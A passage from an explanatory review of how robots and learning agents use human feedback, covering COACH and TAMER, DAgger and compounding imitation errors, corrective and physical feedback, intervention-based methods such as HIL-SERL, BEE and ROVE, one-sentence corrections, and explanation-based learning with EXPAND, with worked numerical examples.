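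The proof for verdicts of 1 and 0 compares policies by their total over an endless series of verdicts, so it does not cover tasks that end on success. When the robot reaches the charger, the task ends and the praise stops. E-COACH maximises the same discounted total as any other reward learner, so the robot would again learn to go back and forth instead of charging.

### Three learners and three simulated teachers

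MacGlashan and colleagues also compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on a grid of eight squares by five. The goal was worth 5, and a row of squares between the start and the goal cost 1 each to enter. A simulated teacher gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's rewards only | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0; reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
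| The task's rewards, plus 1 for each correct action | Kept going in loops to avoid ending the run | Learned best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| The advantage under the learner's current policy | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH worked with all three kinds, but only because the researchers gave it a longer eligibility trace when the feedback was the task's rewards. A designer who does not know how a trainer will give feedback would not know which λ, the parameter that controls the trace's length, to choose.

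The results for TAMER need some caution because the version tested was simplified. According to the update rule in the paper, it added up the feedback for each action, whereas TAMER normally moves its prediction towards the latest feedback. Early praise for a mediocre action would therefore stay in the total until enough blame cancelled it. Shah and colleagues found that TAMER also had difficulty with advantages on their own grid, but they wrote that its exact response to such feedback was unknown.

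### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

To test COACH with a real person and a real robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it moved forwards or backwards, turned one way or the other, or did nothing. The trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller and taught it five behaviours:

- Push–pull: approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
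- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: go to the ball.
- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top.
- Cylinder navigation: go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. TAMER learned only the first three. For the fourth, the trainer taught the ball and the cylinder separately, and TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. For the fifth, the trainer used a technique from animal training: they taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a reward of +4. COACH's slow-fading trace applied this reward to the whole approach. TAMER could not do this because it spread each reward over actions from only the previous 0.2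 to 0.8 seconds.

The trainer was one of the researchers, knew how the algorithm worked, and deliberately used teaching strategies that suited it, such as giving less praise as the robot improved. The robot also did not have to learn to recognise anything, because the researchers had hand-built image features that showed where the pink and orange patches were and roughly how close. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, point out that the study did not compare COACH with newer versions of TAMER and did not properly compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

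### How a small reward can undo a lesson

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which praise made TAMER abandon the behaviour being praised. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which the program added up into one large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward.

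TAMER had learned to predict a larger reward. Suppose that with both objects in view it predicted 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is less than the 3 for moving forward. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, so silence would have been safer than mild praise. A trainer who gradually reduces praise for a learned behaviour, as behaviour analysts recommend, could cause this problem repeatedly.

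In COACH, the sign of the feedback determines the direction of the update, and the size determines only how far the policy moves. A reward of 1 for staying therefore makes staying more likely, even if the trainer gave 4 before. COACH also has no target at which to stop, so if the trainer keeps praising an action, its probability keeps approaching 100% and the learner has fewer chances to discover a better one.

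### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran into this problem when they tried COACH on images from the video game Minecraft. A linear version sometimes became so committed to one action that no amount of feedback could change it. Their Deep COACH used a neural network for the policy and made three other changes:

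- As in Deep TAMER, they trained an image-compressing network in advance, here on 10,000 pictures, so feedback had to train only two small layers.
- They stored each verdict with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and trained on random samples of these stored windows. The update corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the stored actions.
- They added a term that pulls the action probabilities towards equality. If the favourite action leads by only a few percentage points, one or two verdicts can change it, and the trainer quickly sees the effect.

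Two of the researchers trained agents on two tasks in a square room with a gold block in the middle. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. The first task was to find the block, and the second was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. A reward for the second task is hard to write, because an agent that earns a reward at every corner can just stay in one. The researchers ran the game at a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react.

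Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 verdicts. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block reliably, but needed many more verdicts before its behaviour began to change. On the patrol task it stopped often, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH sometimes cut across the room late in training but usually corrected itself soon after. These results come from five runs of the first task and three of the second, with trainers who knew the algorithm. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of both families of methods, warns that performance could depend on the trainer's expertise in giving feedback.

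Deep COACH also departs from the theory behind COACH. The convergence result assumes that the agent samples its actions from the policy, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because random actions would make its behaviour harder to judge. Each piece of feedback is only +1 or −1, so a trainer cannot show how large an improvement was.

### Whether feedback really follows the policy

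In a study by Arumugam and colleagues, trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which the researchers took as evidence that the feedback was policy-dependent. However, most of the feedback was blame for early mistakes, and a trainer with fixed standards would also blame less as the agent made fewer mistakes. The decline is therefore much weaker evidence than the change of sign in the dog experiment.

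*CHARM* (2025) examined differences between trainers. Researchers recruited 46 people in a university building, gave them a questionnaire covering six areas of personal characteristics, and asked them for feedback on two robot tasks. They argue that feedback depends on the trainer as well as on the task and the robot's performance. The study did not test whether the same person would judge an action differently as the learner improves, but it does raise a difficulty for COACH. If one trainer judges by improvement and another by a fixed standard, the same "Good" can mean that an action is better than usual or that it is correct, and COACH cannot tell which.

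## Demonstrations and corrections

A demonstration covers only the states the teacher reaches. A teacher who steers the robot up the left side and along the top row to the charger never shows it what to do on b2, next to the stairwell. Corrections cover such states because the teacher responds to states the learner has reached.

### How copying errors add up

The simplest way to use demonstrations, called behaviour cloning, is to fit a policy that predicts the teacher's action from the state, much as one would train a program to label photographs. This assumes that the learner will meet the same kinds of states as the teacher. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption is false for an agent whose actions affect its next state, and showed that the agent's errors can compound.

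Suppose the learner chooses the wrong action in 1% of the states on the teacher's route, so the error rate ε is 0.01, and a run lasts T = 100 steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the learner would make εT = 1 mistake per run. Now suppose that one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to 100 mistakes, a first mistake at step 2 leads to 99, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

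ε(100 + 99 + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 = 50.5

The exact figure is about 37, because a learner that has already gone wrong cannot make its first mistake again.

The general bound, εT², is 100. It is about twice the first estimate because ε is an average over the whole route. A learner that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right, also has an average error rate of 0.01, and it makes 100 mistakes in every run. Mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 0.0001, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps raises the first estimate from about 0.5 mistakes to about 2.

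Mistakes accumulate more slowly in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time from its own previous output. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes.

### Labels for the learner's own states

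Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects the teacher's answers where the learner needs them:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recording.
2. The learner runs its policy, and the teacher names the right action for each state it visits.
3. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data and fits a new policy.
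4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that does best in a test.

To see why this helps, suppose the learner acts for part of a run and the teacher then takes over. Delaying the takeover by one step gives the learner one more action to choose. If the learner chooses the same action as the teacher would, nothing changes. Otherwise the run gets worse by at most u, the most harm a single mistake can do if the teacher finishes the run. Going from a run by the teacher to a run by the learner takes T such delays, and the learner is wrong in a fraction ε of them on average. The learner's run is therefore worse than the teacher's by at most uTε on average. If runs are scored by the number of wrong actions, u is 1, and the example gives 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake instead of up to 100.

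The value of u depends on whether the teacher can recover. On the robot's floor, a step west from b2 means two extra moves for the teacher. Nobody can recover from a fall into the stairwell, so the rest of the run may be lost. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than εT².

A small ε is also harder to achieve in this bound than in the one for copying, because here ε measures mistakes in the states the learner visits, including difficult ones, and a single policy has to agree with the teacher in nearly all of them. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, with enough runs in each.

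Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a linear controller learned from about 1,000 images per lap. Copying the person's laps did not work better with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method that mixed policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

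In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it had no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the teacher then labelled those positions. The final policies covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in an average stage. In a third test, on handwriting, DAgger raised the share of correctly recognised letters only from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, the learner's previous guess was a small part of its input, so its mistakes had little effect on its next input.

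In DAgger, a human teacher has the odd task of continually naming the right action while the learner does something else. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, the person watches the learner, takes over when they think it necessary, and later hands back control. The learner then imitates what the person did while in control. Most work on robots now uses these takeovers, which researchers call interventions.

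### When copying is enough

The square in εT² comes partly from how the analysis measures error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that copying can achieve a shortfall relative to the teacher that grows only in proportion to T. Their learner uses the logarithmic loss, which is −log p when the learner gives the teacher's action a probability of p. The penalty is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

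Foster and colleagues bounded the chance that the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in a run, instead of the error rate at each step. If that chance is 0.01 in a 100-step run, then even a learner that gets every later step wrong makes at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake on average. More demonstrations reduce this chance, and it does not depend on the number of steps as long as the learner uses the same policy at every step. The teacher must also always act the same way in the same state, and the learner must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. The researchers proved that under these conditions, asking the teacher questions during learning cannot, in general, improve on copying. When the teacher's actions vary, mistakes can again grow with the square of the number of steps, unless they are recoverable.

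Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, with a trained program as the teacher. After they rescaled the rewards to make long and short runs comparable, copying was no worse on long runs than on short ones. This does not contradict the kart experiment, because a linear controller probably could not reproduce a person's steering exactly, however many good laps it learned from. They also accept that copying can be unstable in practice and that interaction with the teacher may help in ways the older theory missed.

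### Correcting an action without naming the right one

DAgger needs the teacher to give the correct action. This is easy when the choice is among four squares, but hardly anyone can say that a robot should have turned at 0.36 radians per second instead of 0.30. People can usually say that it should have turned more sharply.

Argall, Browning and Veloso built on this in *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (2008). An advice operator is a small function that edits recorded data. The robot first learned from demonstrations and then tried the task. The teacher picked out a stretch of the recording and an operator such as "turn more tightly". For each recorded state s and action a in that stretch, the program added a corrected example to the data:

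D ← D ∪ {(s, f(s, a))}

It then fitted the policy again. If f raises the turning speed by a fifth, a recorded speed of 0.30 becomes 0.36. One message corrects every point in a stretch that may last several seconds. On a two-wheeled Segway robot that had to drive to a given position and heading, advice improved the policy learned from the first demonstrations at least as much as further demonstrations did. However, a designer has to write the operators in advance, so they can make only the kinds of change the designer thought of.

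Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar reduced the message further in 2015. In their algorithm, also called COACH but unrelated to that of MacGlashan and colleagues, the person watches the agent and says only "more" or "less" about an action, so h is +1 or −1. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the original rules. The policy is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s), and each correction changes the weights by

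θ ← θ + α(s) h e φ(s)

The constant e is a step size that the designer chooses. The factor α(s) depends on a second model, H(s), which predicts what the teacher will say in that state:

H(s) ← H(s) + β[h − H(s)]

α(s) = |H(s)| + c

This is the second rule for a state described by a single feature with the value 1. Suppose that the robot drives at 0.30 metres per second in such a state, e is 0.1, β is 0.5, c is 0.1, and H starts at 0. If the program updates H before it changes the policy, four messages have these effects:

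| Message | H afterwards | Step size factor α | New speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "More" | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.445 |
| "More" | 0.875 | 0.975 | 0.54 |
| "Less" | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The teacher doesn't need to know the right speed. Repeated messages in the same direction produce larger steps, because the speed is evidently still far from what the teacher wants. When the direction changes, the speed has probably just passed the right value, so the next step is small.

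*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and H with a memory. Its method, D-COACH, turns each correction into a training example with the label a + he, stores it, and trains on it repeatedly. In tests with a simulated teacher, a learner with this memory did better with 20% of its corrections wrong than a learner without the memory did with all of them right. But stored labels go out of date. If later messages had raised the robot's speed to 0.54, training on the label of 0.40 from the first "more" would lower it again. D-COACH keeps only the most recent examples, and Wout and colleagues replaced a similar old example whenever a new one came from a familiar state.

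Ten people trained D-COACH agents to balance a pole on a cart and to drive a simulated racing car from images. Their agents learned faster than DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning method that used the task's reward. After about 75 minutes with an experienced teacher, the driving agent scored an average of 903 in 20 evaluations, where 900 counts as solving the task. Published scores for other methods of the time ranged from 343 to 906. The D-COACH driving score depended on the teacher's experience, and a person had chosen the network's settings to make training easy.

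In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) removed the demonstration session that the earlier version needed to learn to compress images. They say COACH differs from DAgger in its labels, which are improvements on whatever the agent just did rather than the best actions. With COACH, a teacher therefore has to correct the same state several times, but each correction is easier to give.

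### A push as evidence about the goal

All these methods change what the robot does in states like the one the teacher corrected. A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop probably wants a more general change. If the arm only gives way and then returns to its plan, the person will have to push it again on every trip.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan treated the push as evidence about what the arm should be minimising. The arm plans a path ξ with the lowest cost θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists features of the whole path, such as its length and how near it comes to the laptop, and θ says how much each one matters. When a person applies a force u, the program bends the rest of the planned path smoothly in that direction:

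ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹u

The matrix A spreads the push over neighbouring points of the path, and μ sets how far the path bends. The program then assumes that the person prefers the bent path, and changes the weights so that such paths cost less:

θ ← θ − α[Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)]

Suppose the planned path has a nearness to the laptop of 0.8 and a length of 1.0, and the push changes it to one with a nearness of 0.3 and a length of 1.2. The arm starts with a weight of 0 on nearness and 1 on length, and α is 0.5. After one push, the weights are 0.25 and 0.9. The old path still has a slightly lower weighted sum, 1.10 against 1.16. After a second push of the same kind, the weights are 0.5 and 0.8. The old path's sum is now 1.20 and the new one's is 1.11, so the arm keeps away from the laptop without being pushed. It would also do so if the laptop were moved.

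In a user study, people pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned this way than when it only yielded to their pushes. The method can use only the features on its list. As a side effect, the pushes in the example also reduced the weight on length, although the person may have had no opinion about length.

### Demonstrations as a start for reward learning

A learner that only imitates cannot detect that its teacher's strategy was poor. Reward can reveal this, and demonstrations can spare the learner a long search for its first success. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester and colleagues, 2018) combines the two. The learner first trains on recorded human play, then plays for itself, keeping the recordings in memory permanently.

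Ordinary Q-learning on the recordings would not be enough. They contain almost no examples of bad actions, so the network's values for those actions could be anything, and the update would pass the highest of these arbitrary values back to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a margin term for every recorded state:

max [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, a*)

The teacher's action is a*, and the maximum is over all actions. The allowance ℓ(a) is 0 for the teacher's action and a fixed positive number for every other. Suppose the teacher went north from b2, the robot's values are 0.4 for north and 0.5 for west, and the allowance is 0.1. The term is (0.5 + 0.1) − 0.4 = 0.2, so training raises the value of north and lowers the value of west. The term falls to 0 once the value of north is at least 0.1 higher than that of every other action. The full loss also includes the usual Q-learning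 error, a version of that error computed over ten steps, and a penalty on large weights. The margin term applies only to recorded states, so elsewhere the agent learns from reward alone.

Hester and colleagues tested this method on 42 Atari games. Over the first million steps, it scored higher in 41 of them than a strong version of deep Q-learning, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. It also beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, which a learner trained only to copy has no incentive to attempt.

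HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, adds interventions to this method on real robots. A person watches the robot practise and takes over when it is about to get stuck. The program stores everything the robot does in one memory and copies the person's actions into a second one, alongside earlier demonstrations. It then draws half of each training batch from each memory, so the corrections appear often in training, but a critic still estimates their value from the reward that followed. The robots learned precise assembly and other dexterous tasks almost perfectly within 1 to 2.5 hours. On average they succeeded about twice as often as robots that learned by imitation, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

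### Interventions on pretrained robots

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. By 2026, many robots started instead from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can often complete most of a task but fail at a step that requires millimetre precision, such as pushing a plug into a socket. The person mostly corrects the robot at those steps.

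In September 2026, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, used corrections to limit what reinforcement learning may do at such a step. BEE leaves the large model unchanged. For each short stretch of movement the model proposes an action, and a small policy adjusts it. Another network, trained on past interventions, predicts how a person would correct the proposal and how much people's corrections vary in each dimension of the action. For one of the tasks, the small policy has to satisfy, as nearly as it can,

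(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

where D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the policy's action in one of them, âᵢ is the predicted human correction and σᵢ is its predicted spread. Within this limit, the policy seeks the highest reward without straying too far from the model's proposal.

For example, people's corrections to an arm with two joints might have a spread of 0.1 in the first joint and 0.3 in the second. If the policy departs from the predicted correction by 0.15 in the first joint only, the left-hand side is 2.25/2, or about 1.1, which exceeds the limit. The same departure in the second joint only gives 0.125, which is within the limit. The policy therefore stays close to people's corrections where they are consistent and has more room to improve on them where they are not. On a real arm, the spread of people's corrections differed between joints by a factor of about three.

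Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods for improving a fixed model. RLT also uses interventions, but puts the person's action in place of the model's proposal in its training data. DSRL cannot use them at all. Each method had 90 runs on each real task and 45 on the simulated one, and the success rates come from 60 trials per task:

| Task | Original model | RLT | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
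| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 13.3% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% |

The figures for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, precise phase of each task. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much practice as BEE, so BEE's main advantage on that task was faster learning. People still controlled the robot for an average of 31% of BEE's training time, compared with 49% of RLT's. On the cloth task, they controlled it for 65% of BEE's training time.

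Zhao and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL on the snack and bowl tasks, where it never succeeded and the operator had to stay in control more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence of how HIL-SERL performs in its usual setting, because here it had to learn a minute-long task from a few dozen runs without the pretrained model. It is more surprising that DAgger, which started from the same model as BEE, reduced that model's success with the charger from 90% to 63% by imitating the operator's corrections.

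*ROVE* (2026), a June study led by the robot maker XPENG, offers the explanation that interventions are often bad examples. An operator who takes over a humanoid robot using a motion-capture suit has to match its posture, can't feel what it touches, and starts from a position where the robot was about to fail. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress. HG-DAgger, which imitated everything the operators did, also hesitated and performed worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

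The researchers therefore divided each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. Every step costs 1 point, and the end of the adjustment carries a penalty of 500, the same as for a failed run. The attempt and the clumsy takeover thus count as leading to failure, while the recovery leads to success. A critic learns the value V of each state from a target V̂, which adds the rewards over the next few steps to the estimated value of the state after them. It minimises

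|τ − 1{V̂ < V}| × (V̂ − V)²

where 1{V̂ < V} is 1 if the target is below the current estimate and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this gives the average. A higher τ gives more weight to the good outcomes. If the same state led once to −50 and once to −550, the average is −300, but τ = 0.9 gives −100, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. The robot's policy then learns from all the data, with a label on each movement that says whether the critic rated it as an improvement. When the robot works by itself, the program steers it towards movements with the positive label.

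Over three rounds of practice and intervention, success at wiping a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% (9 to 16 of 20 trials), and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7% (17 to 26 of 30). The timing of the penalty may also matter. In a version of the critic that looked further ahead, moving the penalty from the end of the adjustment to the start of the intervention reduced success with the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials.

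Both teams tested DAgger or its variant as a competitor to their own method, and with little data. Even so, their results show that DAgger's guarantee depends on good labels, because the learner can only become as good as the labels it receives. A planning program could easily provide good labels, but a person who grabs a failing robot may not show it the right action.

### What one sentence can repair

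An intervention takes equipment and practice, whereas anyone watching can say "you stopped too high". In August 2026, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, examined which failures such a remark could repair in a robot policy that no longer learns. They ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated household tasks with unfamiliar instructions and sorted the instructions that led to failures by cause. The shares were similar for both models:

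| Cause of failure | Share of failing instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 47–50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle one in the row |
| Chose the wrong object | 22–25% | Takes a can when asked for the milk |
| Moved too far, too little or too weakly | 22–23% | Reaches the right drawer but stops a little too high |
| Dropped part of the plan | 5–7% | Completes the first step and abandons the second |

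Their method can repair only the third kind. A person watches a failed run and writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". The language model GPT-5 mini turns this sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. For one second, the program adds a downward push to whatever the policy does. The push rises smoothly to between 50% and 80% of the largest possible step, then falls back to zero. The policy finishes the task on its own. Such a push cannot convey a correction like "the other bowl" or supply a missing step. It also works on later attempts only if the robot makes much the same error each time.

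After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the policy picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials. It succeeded in all 30 when given one corrective sentence for each run of ten trials that had gone wrong. A second test with a familiar object had the same results. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, as expected for tasks where the robot had lost the plan.

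In simulation, the corrective sentences rescued 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without a correction, which the researchers did not test. A correction can also make the robot fail when it did not need one. When the researchers applied a correction to all 50 runs of a task with a mug and a microwave, it rescued 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures.

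When GPT-5 mini wrote the corrections instead of a person, using the same videos, it fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people contribute a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. A stronger model may do better, though they cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra seemed to understand a robot's tasks but still misjudged heights, angles and timing. The researchers wrote all the human corrections themselves, so the study does not show how well other people would do.

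The robot also learns nothing from such a sentence, and each new task or change of setting needs another. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (November 2026), Bahety, Peri and colleagues tried to make corrections last by combining a sentence with an intervention. The person takes over, shows a better movement and describes the problem, for example that the mug must stay upright when the robot puts it down. A model that understands images and text then writes a small program with two parts. One part detects when the correction applies, such as while the mug is close to the plate. The other calculates a penalty, such as how far the mug tilts. The system checks that the penalty was higher just before the person stepped in than during the correction, and has the model revise the program if it was not. From then on, whenever the correction applies, the robot generates several possible movements and takes the one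 with the lowest predicted penalty.

With three to six corrections per task, a real robot arm completed an average of 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, eight corrections raised the success rate to 84%, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many. HG-DAgger improved when the robot started from exactly the situation the person had corrected, but not in new positions and rooms. One correction about a coffee machine's steam handle prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes where the researchers provoked it. The programs can describe only where things are, so they cannot express "press harder", and they cannot help if none of the movements the robot generates would solve the problem.

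## Explanations of why an action was right or wrong

A correction gives the robot a better action but doesn't explain why it is better. Suppose the robot now sees the floor through a camera, and from b2 the image shows the stairwell to the east and a red poster on the wall behind it. The robot goes east, falls, and hears "Bad". It could learn to avoid stairwells or to avoid posters, because both rules fit what happened. If the trainer draws a box around the stairwell, or adds "because of the stairs", only the first rule still fits. An explanation adds to the verdict either the features that mattered or a comparison with what would have been better.

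Pointing out which features mattered doesn't help a learner that can't choose between features. A robot with one table entry for each move on each square has no features to choose from, and a robot whose only inputs are its distances from the stairs is already using the right ones.

### When the easy feature is the wrong one

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested explanations on agents that had to pick the odd one out of four objects, such as the only green one. The objects differed in position, colour, texture, and shape or size. During training, a program described each object as the agent reached it and, after the agent chose, explained why the choice was right or wrong. The agent's network had to predict these sentences as an extra output. The agent received no sentences during the tests.

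In a two-dimensional room, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained without them. In a three-dimensional room, the figures were 93% and 30%, and 30% is close to guessing. Agents trained without explanations in the two-dimensional room learned to use position and, in part, colour, but hardly learned to use shape or texture. In an easier version where only position or colour mattered, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them.

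Another experiment resembled the choice between the stairwell and the poster. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by choosing on any one of them. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. When the explanations in training mentioned only shape, agents chose by shape 88% of the time, and when they mentioned only texture, agents chose by texture 86% of the time. The rewards were the same in every case, so the explanations determined which of the three equally successful rules the agents learned.

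Explanations did not help when they were drawn at random, or when the agent received them as input instead of having to predict them. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing helped much less than sentences about its actions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their agents had to learn the language along with the task, from many repetitions of similar sentences. A program can supply that many sentences, but a person would soon tire of writing them.

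### EXPAND: marking what matters

A trainer can give a reason with less effort by marking part of an image. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used such marks in EXPAND, a method for agents that learn from images, the task's reward and a trainer's verdicts. It works as follows:

1. Every few episodes, the program shows the trainer a recording of a recent run.
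2. The trainer judges actions as good or bad and marks the objects that mattered. Software detects and tracks likely objects, so the trainer mostly removes boxes from irrelevant ones.
3. The program makes five copies of each judged image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
4. The agent learns from the reward, the verdicts, and a comparison between the original image and the copies.

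Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it hides detail without adding anything. A blacked-out patch could look like an object, and in one of their tasks the destination is a black square.

The agent is a deep Q-learner, and two extra losses adjust its action values. The first, the advantage loss, comes from the verdict. If the trainer calls action a good, the loss is the gap between a and the action with the highest value:

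L_A = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the trainer calls a bad and a currently has the highest value, the loss is

L_A = Q(s, a) − [max Q(s, a′) − 0.05]

where the maximum now covers only the other actions. If a bad action does not have the highest value, the loss is 0. Suppose the robot on b2 values west at 0.6, north at 0.5, east at 0.2 and south at 0.1. "Good" for north gives a loss of 0.1, and training reduces it until north is worth as much as west. "Bad" for west gives 0.6 − (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.15, and training lowers west relative to north until west no longer has the highest value, at which point the loss drops to 0.

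Under this loss, "good" means that no other action is better, whatever the agent usually does, whereas in COACH praise is relative to the agent's current behaviour. If a trainer praised the detour west as an improvement, an EXPAND agent would learn to value it as highly as the direct route.

The second loss, the invariance loss, comes from the explanation. If fᵢ(s) is the i-th blurred copy of s, g is the number of copies and |A| is the number of actions, then

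L_I = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

Suppose the trainer has marked the stairwell, and blurring the rest of the image, including the poster, changes the value of north from 0.5 to 0.3 and east from 0.2 to 0.4. The other two values stay the same, so the average difference is 0.1. The network's values therefore partly depended on parts of the image that should not matter, and training reduces this dependence. A network could also reach a loss of 0 by giving every image the same values, but the reward and the verdicts prevent that.

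The total feedback loss is L_A + 0.1 L_I. The program calculates L_A on the blurred copies as well as the original, so one verdict provides six training examples. When Guan and colleagues used the copies in only one of the two losses, the agents still learned faster than with plain verdicts, but using them in both worked best.

### Five tasks and a failed alternative

In most of their experiments, Guan and colleagues simulated the teacher, using a trained agent to supply the verdicts and a hand-written program to mark the objects. They compared EXPAND against the same learner without explanations and against DQN-TAMER, which combines deep Q-learning with TAMER's predictions of the trainer's verdicts.

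| Task | Objects marked | Result with EXPAND |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi: take the right passenger to the destination | Taxi, passenger, destination | Near-optimal with 35% fewer samples |
| Pong | Ball and both paddles | Near-optimal with 35% fewer samples |
| Enduro: overtake cars for 1,000 steps | The player's car, lanes, cars ahead | Scored over 60 after 80,000 samples; DQN-TAMER needed 120,000 |
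| Asterix | The player, nearby enemies and targets | Considerably higher score than DQN-TAMER |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | The player and nearby objects, such as the key, monster or ladders | No better than plain verdicts, but better than DQN-TAMER |

The samples are steps of play. The teacher gave feedback at fixed intervals, so the agents also needed about 30 to 35% fewer verdicts in the first three tasks. Guan and colleagues do not explain the exception. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long sequence of moves to get the key and leave the room, and knowing which objects matter may not help much in finding that sequence.

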